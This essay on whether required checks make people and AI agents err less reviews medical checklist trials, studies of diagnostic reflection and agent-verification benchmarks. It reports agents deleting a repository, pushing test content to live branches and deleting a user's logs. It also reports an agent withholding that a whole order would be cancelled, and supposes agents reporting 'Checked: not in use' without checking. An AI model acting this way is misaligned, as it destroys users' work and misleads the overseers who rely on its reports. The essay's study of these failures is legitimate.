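The BetterBirth trial tested whether better implementation is enough. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues paired 120 health facilities in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and randomly chose one from each pair to receive a childbirth checklist and eight months of coaching (*Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, 2017). Coaches visited each of the chosen facilities an average of 42 times, worked with its leaders and fed back data on its progress, and a staff member acted as local champion. This was close to the support that critics said Ontario had lacked.

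Two months into the programme, independent observers watching a sample of births found that attendants performed 73 per cent of 18 essential practices in the coached facilities and 42 per cent in the others. Yet among more than 157,000 births, a mother or baby died or the mother suffered serious harm in 15.1 per cent of cases with the programme and 15.3 per cent without it. In a trial this large, such a small difference makes a big benefit very unlikely.

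This may be partly because the checklist led attendants to measure blood pressure much more often but not to give more magnesium sulfate. High blood pressure can be a sign of a condition that leads to fatal seizures, which the drug helps prevent. The programme supplied no medicines or clinical training, so some facilities may have been unable to act on a bad reading. Where that happened, the measurement had no value in the decision-theory sense, because it could not change the treatment. Other important practices improved but remained uncommon, and even with coaching only 35 per cent of attendants cleaned their hands properly.

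Adherence also fell after the coaching ended. Four months later, it was 62 per cent, and attendants used the checklist at admission in 17 per cent of births, down from 57 per cent.

In *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, a later analysis of the observed births, each additional practice that an attendant performed was associated with 18 per cent lower odds that the baby would die. But coached attendants performed five or six more practices per birth at two months. If each one had cut the odds by 18 per cent, the odds of death would have fallen by about two-thirds, which would almost certainly have shown up in a trial of this size. The association probably arises because attendants complete more of the steps when a birth is going well, a bias that also affects the Dutch surgical figures.

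A Brazilian trial in intensive care also found that checklists, combined with other measures, improved care processes without reducing deaths. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 118 units to either usual care or a program in which staff used a checklist on daily rounds, set goals for each patient and had a colleague prompt doctors about missed items. Staff in the program sedated patients less heavily, used fewer catheters and rated their teamwork more highly. The adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital was 1.02.

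### Michigan and its English copy

The most famous success also came from intensive care. A central line is a tube that runs into a large vein, and bacteria that enter along it can cause a fatal blood infection. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues gave staff a short list of precautions, such as washing their hands and covering the patient with a sterile sheet, and let nurses stop a doctor who missed one, except in an emergency. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* reports that infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central line use within 18 months.

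The checklist was a small part of the project. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape says that for a hospital to take part, its chief executive had to sign a letter of commitment and meet the team regularly. The team had to include a doctor, a nurse and a hospital leader, and it spent five months on training and data collection before anyone used the checklist on a patient. Leape thinks Ontario's officials believed the popular story that a simple checklist saves lives and left out most of this work.

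England then repeated the programme in the *Matching Michigan* study (2013). Bion and colleagues introduced it to groups of intensive care units in stages, so they could compare units that had started with units that had not. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days over two years, but they were already falling in units that had not yet started, and the decline did not speed up after the training began. English hospitals had been working on infections for years. Some of Michigan's improvement could also have happened without the project, but Michigan had no comparison group, so its study could not show whether it did.

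### What depends on having a team

The programmes with the best results tended to train staff before introducing the checklist, have leaders who backed it, let staff see the data, and give someone the authority to stop the procedure. BetterBirth had most of these features but didn't give anyone that authority, and it still failed to reduce harm. The features therefore seem helpful but not sufficient. Attendants who find a problem also need the drug, skill or colleague to fix it.

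Researchers know less about why the surgical checklist works when it does. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) analysed one of the Norwegian hospitals again in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* and found that surgical infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 per cent. The share of patients who received antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5 to 63.1 per cent. That rise is too small to explain the drop in infections, because even if antibiotics at the right time prevented every infection, it would have lowered the rate only to about 6 per cent. Something else contributed, perhaps keeping patients warmer, better communication or a different mix of operations.

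Leape's explanation is that checklists improve communication. He was a surgeon for 25 years and says it never occurred to him then that anyone else might share responsibility for operating on the correct side. On this view, a nurse who has just given her name and heard the plan is more willing to interrupt the surgeon, and going through the list of facts is mostly a way to build a team. The Norwegian evidence partly supports this. Staff said they could handle complex situations better with the checklist, but Haugen and colleagues surveyed attitudes to safety in the operating room and did not find the improvement they had expected.

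If Leape is right, much of the benefit would not carry over to a single AI agent, because it does not work in a team where junior staff may be embarrassed or afraid of the surgeon. A tool gate can copy the checklist's factual items more easily. It does not rely on anyone to fill in a form honestly, and it can block an action that a nurse could stop only by persuading someone.

An operation on the wrong part of the body is the outcome most like a mistaken deletion, but it is so rare that these studies provide almost no evidence about it. Taylor and colleagues mention a group of Canadian hospitals that had four such operations in the year before the checklist and none in the year after. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four fell in the earlier year, and a hospital with the opposite record would have been less likely to report it.

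A second person of any rank can catch that kind of error because they may have information the first person lacks. For example, the nurse who spoke to the patient that morning may remember which knee hurt. A second model call that reviews an agent's action, like Tang and colleagues' verifier, has no such extra information because it is given only what the agent has already seen.

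## Do people make fewer errors when they are made to stop and think?

Many safety rules only require the person about to act to think again about what they already know, without involving a second person or new information. Much of the evidence on whether this works comes from doctors making diagnoses, where there are plenty of errors to study. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, put the share of wrong diagnoses in emergency medicine at up to one in five.

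Forced deliberation can mean giving people more time, telling them to reflect, or setting them a structured task, such as listing the evidence against their first answer. These methods have had different results.

Researchers also disagree about why doctors make mistakes. Some blame haste, arguing that the doctor knows enough to get the answer right but settles on the first diagnosis that comes to mind, and that slower reasoning would catch the error. Others argue that the doctor has never learned the relevant medicine, or lacks a fact about the patient, and cannot fill the gap by thinking harder. A pause should be enough to reduce errors caused by haste, but it should reduce errors caused by missing knowledge only if the doctor learns something during it.

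### Telling doctors to slow down

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues gave 20 computer-based cases to 204 residents (doctors in specialist training). They told those who volunteered in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and those who volunteered in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took longer per case (89 seconds, against 69 for the quick group) but was about as accurate (45.0 per cent right, against 44.5).

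Because the groups came from different years, a weaker group in 2011 could have hidden a benefit. In *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to instructions to work quickly or slowly. The slow group took 73 seconds per case and the fast group 55, but accuracy again did not differ. Studies of this size could miss a benefit of two or three percentage points, but probably not one of ten points.

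The doctors given an extra 20 seconds may already have had enough time. ALQahtani and colleagues did find in 2016 that novices made more errors under severe time pressure, but the researchers also kept telling them they were falling behind, which may have made them anxious.

Norman and colleagues found that residents spent 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong. Hard cases both take longer and produce more mistakes, so this doesn't show that thinking longer caused the errors. Comparing doctors by experience gives stronger evidence. In the 2015 experiment, the emergency physicians got 71 per cent of cases right and the residents 43 per cent, and the physicians were also 11 seconds faster. Researchers can't assign experience at random, but a gap of 28 points is hard to explain if doctors err mainly because they think too quickly.

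Letting doctors choose which cases to reconsider also achieved little. In another 2015 experiment, *Reflecting on diagnostic errors*, Monteiro and colleagues had residents diagnose cases quickly and then offered them a second look at any they liked. The residents were more likely to reopen cases they had got wrong, so they had some sense of where their errors were. But they had made errors in about half the cases, and they changed their diagnosis in only 8 per cent of those.

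A firmer way to make people reflect is to give them a set of questions. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a set called SLOW, which asks doctors whether they are sure, what is missing from the data, what if the opposite were true, and what the worst case would be. The test cases were written to lead doctors into biased judgements, so a pause should have been most likely to help there. According to a 2020 brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, SLOW had no effect on accuracy.

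### Listing what doesn't fit

Silvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and their colleagues developed a more demanding method, deliberate reflection. After making a first diagnosis, the doctor:

1. goes back to the case and writes down its features
2. marks the ones that don't fit the diagnosis
3. lists other plausible diagnoses and checks the features against each of them
4. keeps the first diagnosis or changes it.

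Mamede and colleagues tested this in 2010 on residents who had just worked on one disease and then tended to diagnose it in patients who looked similar but had something else. Their accuracy improved when they went back over those cases with the structured method. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic education, describes a study of 79 residents in which reflection cut the share who confirmed a misleading diagnosis in the referral from 25.9 to 17.6 per cent. Reflection also raised accuracy from 49.1 to 62.0 per cent when the referral was correct, so it did more than make the residents distrust referrals.

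The method has helped less reliably when the case was easy or the doctor knew too little. In one of the group's experiments, residents benefited only on complex cases and medical students only on simple ones. This makes sense if reflection helps people use knowledge they already have. Residents don't need help with a simple case, and rereading the notes can't lead students to a disease they have never learned about.

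Not all the results are favourable. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) compared a short and a long version of guided reflection with first impressions in 186 students, and neither version improved accuracy. The students may have known too little to benefit, but that explanation is weak without a separate measure of their knowledge.

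Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, put the average benefit in perspective. They express it as an effect size:

effect size = (average score with the method − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) estimated an effect size of 0.38 for guided reflection. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor who reflected would outscore about 65 per cent of those who did not. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) estimated 0.20 for a broader set of tools, which corresponds to about 58 per cent. Prakash and colleagues searched only for work published up to 2016, before the disappointing trials by Lambe's and O'Sullivan's teams, so their figure may be too high even for guided reflection.

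The 2022 analysis started with 29 studies and 2,732 participants, but its estimate excludes three studies in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand. It found no factor that reliably predicted a larger benefit, so the claim that reflection works best on hard or misleading cases rests on individual experiments.

Teaching people to reflect deliberately may not be enough to make them do it. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice residents studied examples of deliberate reflection and explained the procedure on video. One to three weeks later, they diagnosed new cases without being prompted to reflect, and were no more accurate than residents who had only practised diagnosing. This gives some support to requiring reflection each time, although the residents may already have been reflecting on difficult cases without any training.

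### A checklist that supplies something

AHRQ's brief distinguishes checklists that only prompt thinking, with items such as "What else can it be?", from those that supply content, such as a list of diseases to consider. In 2013, Shimizu and colleagues compared both types with medical students' intuitive diagnoses. On difficult cases, the list of possible diseases improved accuracy, but the general prompts did not. On easy cases, using a checklist reduced accuracy.

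Other results are mixed. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* summarizes one study in which a checklist for reading heart tracings cut average errors from 1.04 to 0.39, and another in which a checklist for chest X-rays raised the share of abnormalities that students correctly detected from 41.9 to 50.1 per cent. But a later comparison on heart tracings found no clear benefit from either kind of checklist it tested, and the only study AHRQ lists from a real clinic found no clear benefit either. AHRQ warns that experiments may overstate the benefit of checklists, because they often use hard cases and inexperienced doctors, and participants have to use the checklist every time.

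As AHRQ explains, the surgical checklist mostly catches slips, where the team has the right plan but forgets a step or marks the wrong limb. Slips are easier to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because a doctor with the wrong diagnosis has the wrong plan, and asking "What else can it be?" doesn't show what is missing.

One of the listed experiments comes close to directly testing the two accounts. In 2013, Sibbald and colleagues had 191 residents examine a simulator that imitates a patient's heart and lungs. The residents gave a diagnosis, worked through a checklist and gave a final diagnosis. Half of them, chosen at random, could go back to the simulator while using the checklist. In that half, ten residents changed to the right diagnosis and one changed to a wrong one. In the other half, who could only think again, two changed to the right diagnosis and two to a wrong one.

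Only 15 residents switched between a right and a wrong answer, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, both halves had the same checklist and opportunity to reconsider, and only the half that could gather more evidence improved.

### Thinking before seeing an AI's advice

People who receive advice from an AI can also save effort by accepting it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways to interrupt this habit. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

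In the two ordinary designs, the advice appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or commit to their own answer first and then decide whether to revise that answer.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
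| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but on the questions where the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice. A gain of 19 points on this quarter of the questions should have raised the overall score by almost five points, but the overall score rose by only one. Participants must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, presumably because they rejected some good advice. Forcing could still be worthwhile where following bad advice would do serious harm.

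The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so making people wait may have worked as well as making them commit to an answer, but the experiment was too small to rank the designs. A pause alone could help here because participants had the photograph in front of them and could look for the answer while they waited.

Later accounts tend to stress that people disliked being forced to think. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective designs as often seeming frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In the 2021 experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex, but the small differences in how much they liked and trusted the system could be due to chance. Participants who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation does not show that a design must be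 unpleasant to be effective, because people who trust an adviser are more likely to follow its bad advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that being made to stop and think mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. This was true on the full task, where the share who found the best replacement despite wrong advice rose from 2 to 11 per cent among these people and from 3 to 6 per cent among the rest. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the simpler task of finding the right ingredient.

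Attempts to extend the result to other tasks have been less successful. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to write their own response before seeing the AI's. Writing first did not offset the harm from false statements in the AI's text, and participants relied on the AI more once they no longer had to do it, perhaps to save effort. The paper recommends forcing people to think only when the AI is not highly confident. That would save them some effort, but it would also remove the check on the AI's confident mistakes. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three designs meant to make people think did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

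### What a pause can recover

The meal experiment fits the haste account well. When the AI's advice was wrong, people without the AI found the right ingredient about half the time, so many of those who followed the advice could have done better by looking at the photograph themselves. Deliberate reflection has worked in similar conditions, when a misleading cue drew doctors away from an answer they could have reached.

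Missing knowledge explains three findings that haste does not: slower doctors were no more accurate, experienced doctors were both faster and better, and the checklist helped only residents who could return to the simulator. Haste and missing knowledge both cause errors, but a rule that demands reflection without new evidence can correct only the errors caused by haste. People gain a little from such a rule because they overlook things, while an ideal Bayesian reasoner would gain nothing because it would already have drawn every conclusion the evidence supports.

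If an organization requires reflection anyway, it should ask for the evidence against the proposed action, since general appeals to be careful have worked least well. It should also make that evidence easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on an AI only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

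Most of these experiments also don't let participants gather more information, which is one way reflection could help. A doctor who notices that a written case lacks a blood test cannot order one, as they could in a clinic. AHRQ lists extra tests and scans among the possible drawbacks of diagnostic checklists, but before an irreversible action, the extra test may be the main benefit. Someone asked to list the evidence that a storage volume is unused may discover that they have none, but this prevents a loss only if they then have to check whether it is in use.

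## Do AI agents make fewer errors when they are made to check?

Agents are easier to study than doctors in one respect, because researchers can run the same agent on the same task with and without a compulsory check. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for 17 ways of making a coding agent check its work. They tested seven models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, such as configuring a web server, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs from open-source projects. Without any added checks, the models solved an average of 55 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

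The 17 designs fall into four layers, based on when the check happens and who does it. Initial instructions tell the agent to run what it has made, inspect the output and fix any faults. Reminders arrive while the agent is working, either after an edit or every few turns. Completion gates run when the agent tries to finish. Some ask it to review its changes or run tests, while others reject the work without finding a fault and tell the agent to continue. In independent review, a second model, called the critic, examines the work in a fresh context. The critic can run its own tests but cannot change anything, and the agent makes repairs based on its findings.

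The table shows the change in percentage points compared with no added check.

| Layer | Designs | Terminal-Bench, average | SWE-bench Verified, average | Single models, either benchmark | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | −8.3 to +12.6 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | −4.6 to +14.9 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
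| Completion gates | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | −10.7 to +17.9 | 1.48 to 1.76 for gates that reject |
| Independent review | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | −3.4 to +20.7 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

Agents could have checked their work much more often. In the Terminal-Bench runs without added checks, only 6.2 to 13.6 per cent of the turns in which an agent edited a file were followed by a recognizable check before the next edit or the end of the run, depending on the model. The other edits may still have been checked, since an agent can sensibly make several edits and then test them together. When a reminder followed an edit, agents ran a recognizable check within two turns 58 to 72 per cent of the time.

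Agents that received reminders also wrote 14 to 25 per cent less text on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because they caught mistakes before building on them.

### Gains for some models, losses for others

The effect of checking differs widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.7-Max improved with all 13 designs in which the agent checks its own work, while Kimi-K2.7-Code did worse with ten of them. Telling agents to run and check their work before finishing raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 10.7 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by the same amount. Across all combinations of design, model and benchmark, self-checking lowered the score in 47 of 182 cases, and independent review lowered it in five of 56.

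Small changes in how an instruction was presented also seemed to matter. The same initial instruction raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 3.9 points when it came with the developer's standing instructions and lowered it by 1.1 points when it came with the user's request.

Some of this variation is probably chance. One extra success raises a model's score by just over a point, so a change of a few points reflects only a few runs. The gains may also be too high overall. Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks using the models' performance without added checks, partly to include tasks with room for improvement. If the same runs served as the comparison, some of the improvement is regression to the mean. Nearly all of a model's results on a benchmark are also measured against the same set of comparison runs, so an unlucky set would make every design look good. That could be why all 17 designs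 appeared to help MiniMax-M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

These problems matter less when comparing one design with another. On Terminal-Bench, the best form of independent review raised scores by 9.5 points and the best completion gate by 6.0. On SWE-bench Verified, the two performed about equally well, but the gate cost about 50% more than no check, while the review added almost no cost.

Gates that reject finished work can lead agents to change correct solutions. An agent told only that its work isn't good enough has to guess what to change. After a rejection, agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in 86 to 96 per cent of runs, although more than half of the runs without a gate ended in a correct solution.

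### When the check does the damage

One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to set up a Git repository that automatically publishes its branches on a web server. Qwen3.7-Max passed this task without an instruction to verify its work but failed it with one. It tested the web addresses in both cases, but with the instruction it then deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This removed the deployment hook, the script that publishes new code. The agent tried to rebuild what it had deleted but still failed the task.

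Kimi-K2.7-Code failed the same task in a similar way. When a completion gate prompted it to recheck its work, it pushed test content to the published branches and left it there.

Each of these mistakes happened in a sandbox and caused one task to fail. On a company's real repository, the compulsory check would itself have been the destructive action. An agent may treat an instruction to test something as permission to alter it, which is another reason to limit checks to read actions or run them on a disposable copy.

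Other checks did no harm but tested the wrong thing. Kimi-K2.7-Code failed a task after confirming that a document compiled but overlooking forbidden word substitutions in it. DeepSeek V4-Flash failed another after confirming that a rewritten database query returned the right results but not that it ran fast enough.

### Why a second model helps

The critic often did better because it tried a case that the agent had not tested. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in log entries. It tested the pattern and reported that it was finished. The critic then tried an entry with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent used that failure to fix the pattern and passed. In another run, MiniMax-M2.5 found the same fault without a critic after a gate rejected its work, so a second model isn't always necessary.

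It is hard to tell which feature of independent review produces the benefit. In this experiment, the critic started with a fresh context, ran its own tests and was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a different model from the one that did the work. An agent reviewed by a second copy of itself might gain less. The agents that checked their own work could also run new tests, so access to new information cannot fully explain the benefit.

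Showing the critic the agent's full record, instead of just the task and the changes, improved results on Terminal-Bench but not consistently elsewhere, and raised the critic's cost by 29 to 43 per cent. On 18 visual tasks, such as building a game or a product viewer, human raters who did not know which version was which preferred the reviewed work to the unreviewed work, and by a larger margin when the critic had seen only the changes.

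Further review brought smaller gains. With one critic, the models solved 62.7 per cent of Terminal-Bench tasks at $0.47 per attempt. They solved 65.8 per cent at $0.62 with four critics, and 66.1 per cent at $0.77 with four rounds of review by one critic. A second round of review raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5 to 70.2 per cent but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7 to 58.3 per cent.

This evidence bears only indirectly on investigation before an irreversible action. Most of the checks came after an edit, in a sandbox where the agent could repair any damage, and the benchmarks score the final result rather than harm done along the way. A critic that inspects finished work could help with a database migration if the harness first ran the migration on a copy and gave the critic the result. But it would be too late to prevent a deletion, so the harness would have to call the critic while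 the deletion request was still pending and let it query the live system.

### A coding agent that read less before editing

Logs of ordinary work offer some evidence on reading before writing. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), published in spring, analyzes 6,852 Claude Code sessions. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis as apparently the work of Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, and reports similar complaints from other heavy users.

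| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis attributes the problem to the model reasoning less before it acted. On this account, an agent with little room to reason takes the easiest action, which is to edit without reading. The analysis describes edits that broke the surrounding code or inserted new lines between a comment and the function it explained.

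The figures cannot establish that cause because they come from one user's logs, and the user's work changed during the same weeks. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more, across ten projects, by early March. Some of that work may have needed less reading. The early figures are also based on only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the March period.

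Claude wrote the analysis itself, for a user who already believed that quality had collapsed. The user could not supply most of January's logs for comparison because, according to the introduction, Claude had deleted them.

The timing is also awkward. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
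- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after a wider set of evaluations showed a 3 per cent drop.

Only the first of these falls within the period of the decline, and most of the decline came before it. Files read per edit had already dropped from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote in a reply posted as bcherny that on 9 February the program had begun letting the model decide how long to reason. This earlier change fits the timing of the decline better, but nobody has tested whether it caused the drop in reading.

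Cherny also objected that Claude had misread some of the data in its analysis. Anthropic had started hiding the model's reasoning from users at about the same time, so the stored transcripts did not include it. Claude may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. The counts of reads and edits do not depend on the stored reasoning, so they remain valid even if the explanation is wrong.

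Anthropic's account supports part of the complaint. The company concedes that lowering the effort was the wrong choice and that longer reasoning generally produces better output. Its internal tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium effort, and at first they did not reproduce the users' problems. If a team relies on an agent to read files before editing them, a change of settings can therefore make the agent stop doing so without the developer's tests revealing it. An editing tool that rejects changes to unread files would do so at any effort setting.

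None of the three changes explains the PocketOS deletion. The agent used one of the affected models, but it ran in Cursor and acted four days after Anthropic had dealt with the last change.

### Reasoning with nothing new to go on

If an agent already has the relevant facts, extra reasoning may help it apply them. In 2025, Anthropic described a "think" tool that lets the model write down a thought in the middle of a task but fetches no information and changes nothing. Anthropic tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated customer service.

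On airline tasks, the score rose from 0.370 to 0.570 when the model had the tool and the prompt included examples of how to reason about the airline's rules. The tool alone helped much less. On shop tasks, where the rules are easier to follow, the score rose from 0.783 to 0.812 without examples. Anthropic found no benefit when the task needed only one tool call or had few rules. It has since advised developers to use the model's built-in extended thinking instead in most cases.

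The large airline gain cannot be credited to thinking alone, because the examples also showed the model how to interpret the rules. The model could also choose when to use the tool. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, instead required a private thought before every step. They tested five models in three settings, and success rates fell in ten of the 15 combinations of model and setting. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 44 to 52 per cent on airline tasks but fell from 73.3 to 65.5 per cent on shop tasks.

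In one run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The agent without compulsory thinking explained that it could cancel only the whole order and asked for confirmation, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent that had to think before acting wrote itself a note about confirming the details, then asked the customer to confirm the reason for cancelling. It never mentioned that the rest of the order would be cancelled too, so the customer agreed.

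Li and colleagues then took failed conversations and inserted the missing information before the agent's first change to the database. Inserting this information corrected the change more often than inserting extra words or the agent's private thoughts. Prompting agents to disclose such facts also recovered some of the loss from compulsory thinking. So if an action needs a person's approval, requiring the agent to tell the person what will happen is likely to do more good than requiring it to think privately.

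Too much reasoning can also make models worse at simple choices. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) gave small models 200 requests and asked them to choose the right function from two to four candidates and fill in its details. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 44 per cent of the time when it answered at once, 64 per cent when it could first write 32 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less), and 25 per cent when it could write 256. It almost stopped choosing the wrong candidate with 32 tokens of reasoning, but with 256 it did so again and also invented functions that did not exist. For example, it responded to a question about the weather by calling an invented function for photosynthesis.

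A larger model from the same family showed the same pattern, but a model from another family still did better with long reasoning than with none. None of these models has more than seven billion parameters or had been trained to reason at length. Their sharp drop in performance is weak evidence about the models that companies now connect to production systems, but it is a good reason to test any fixed reasoning requirement on the model that will follow it.

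### Reasoning instead of looking

A more relevant danger for irreversible actions is that an agent skips a check it could have made and relies on its own reasoning instead. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, use "overthinking" to mean relying on internal reasoning when feedback is available. They identified three forms of it in agents fixing software bugs. Some agents kept planning and hardly acted. Some issued several dependent actions at once, assuming each would succeed. Others gave up because they predicted failure without trying anything.

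A language model scored about 3,900 agent runs from 0 to 10 for signs such as long planning and giving up early, and models with higher scores solved fewer bugs. Part of this link is built into the score, since an agent that gives up early will usually fail. Hard bugs could also cause both long planning and failure.

Thinking for longer does not necessarily mean overthinking in this sense. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1 per cent of the bugs at high reasoning effort, with an average overthinking score of 2.4, compared with 21.0 per cent and a score of 2.8 at low effort. An agent that can reason for longer may be more likely to realize that it needs to look. This fits the explanation given for the Claude Code logs, although o1 is an old model and the difference in scores is small.

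*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning replaced a lookup. One agent did a calculation by reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, while the same agent without explicit reasoning ran the code and got it right. Another concluded that an online document was inaccessible and returned a disclaimer without searching for it. A third started with a strong guess and wrote a search query that could only confirm it. These selected examples do not show how often this happens, but the third agent would have satisfied a rule that only required a search.

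### Longer reasoning or another look

Researchers can also give an agent a fixed amount of computation and vary how the agent uses it. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thinking vs. Doing*, with an agent based on Gemma 3 12B that carried out tasks on simulated websites. Reasoning briefly before each action raised the agent's success rate from 15 to 24 per cent.

The researchers then tried two ways of making the agent reconsider more. In one, the agent had to "wait and think again" before each action. It changed its plan 15 per cent of the time, mostly to reorder the steps. In the other, the harness prompted the agent to reconsider after it declared the task finished, while it could still use the website. It changed course about 25 per cent of the time. In one task, the agent had found the right address in an address book but had not changed it, as the task required, and it went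 back to do so.

Reconsidering with access to the website raised the success rate to at least 28 per cent, while spending a similar amount of computation on longer reasoning added less than three points. Shen and colleagues say this is because thinking for longer "simply reorganizes information that the agent already has." Similarly, the doctors improved their diagnoses only when they could go back to the patient simulator.

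The gap between the two methods was only one or two of the test's 62 tasks, so it could be chance. When the harness repeated the prompt to look again several times, the agent sometimes became confused and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Similarly, *Learning When to Plan* (2025) found that agents did best when they planned at some steps but not at every one.

Review can still help when it adds no new information. Tang and colleagues' verifier made agents much more likely to continue safely, and the "think" tool helped on airline tasks. In both cases, though, the agent already had the relevant information in its context.

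## How does required checking turn into box-ticking, and what keeps it useful?

Suppose a company requires its agents to confirm that a storage volume is unused before they delete it. An agent requests a deletion with the note "Checked: not in use." The agent may have run a query and been prepared to stop if it found a live service. It may have run the query but been prepared to ignore the result. Or it may not have run a query at all. If the volume really is unused, the company gets the same note and the same harmless deletion in all three cases.

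The rule requires evidence that a check took place, but a check is useful only if some possible result would change the decision. In the earlier deletion example, 98 per cent of volumes were safe to delete, so an agent that always writes "not in use" is right 98 per cent of the time. A careful agent behaves differently only on the other 2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent ignores fewer than one bad finding in 20, the company would have to watch it respond correctly to about 60 bad findings in a row. With bad findings in only 2 per cent of cases, that would take about 3,000 deletion requests.

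### Why procedures drift from the work

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that schools, hospitals and companies adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them to. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, the organization keeps it on paper, lets staff carry on as before and avoids inspecting too closely. If Meyer and Rowan are right, required checks will produce near-perfect records and little change in practice, particularly where the check is slow and the record goes to an outsider. Ontario's hospitals, which reported at least 98 per cent use of the surgical checklist, fit this prediction well.

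Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors often cannot examine the work itself, so they examine the organization's systems for controlling it. The organization then learns to produce records that an auditor can check. On his account, stricter auditing brings more and tidier records whether or not anyone learns more about the work.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Agents that look things up more often may well make fewer mistakes when nobody rewards them for it. Rewarding lookups should make agents do more of them, and the number would then stop being a sign of care. The effect should be strongest in training, which adjusts a model over thousands of attempts towards whatever earns a high score.

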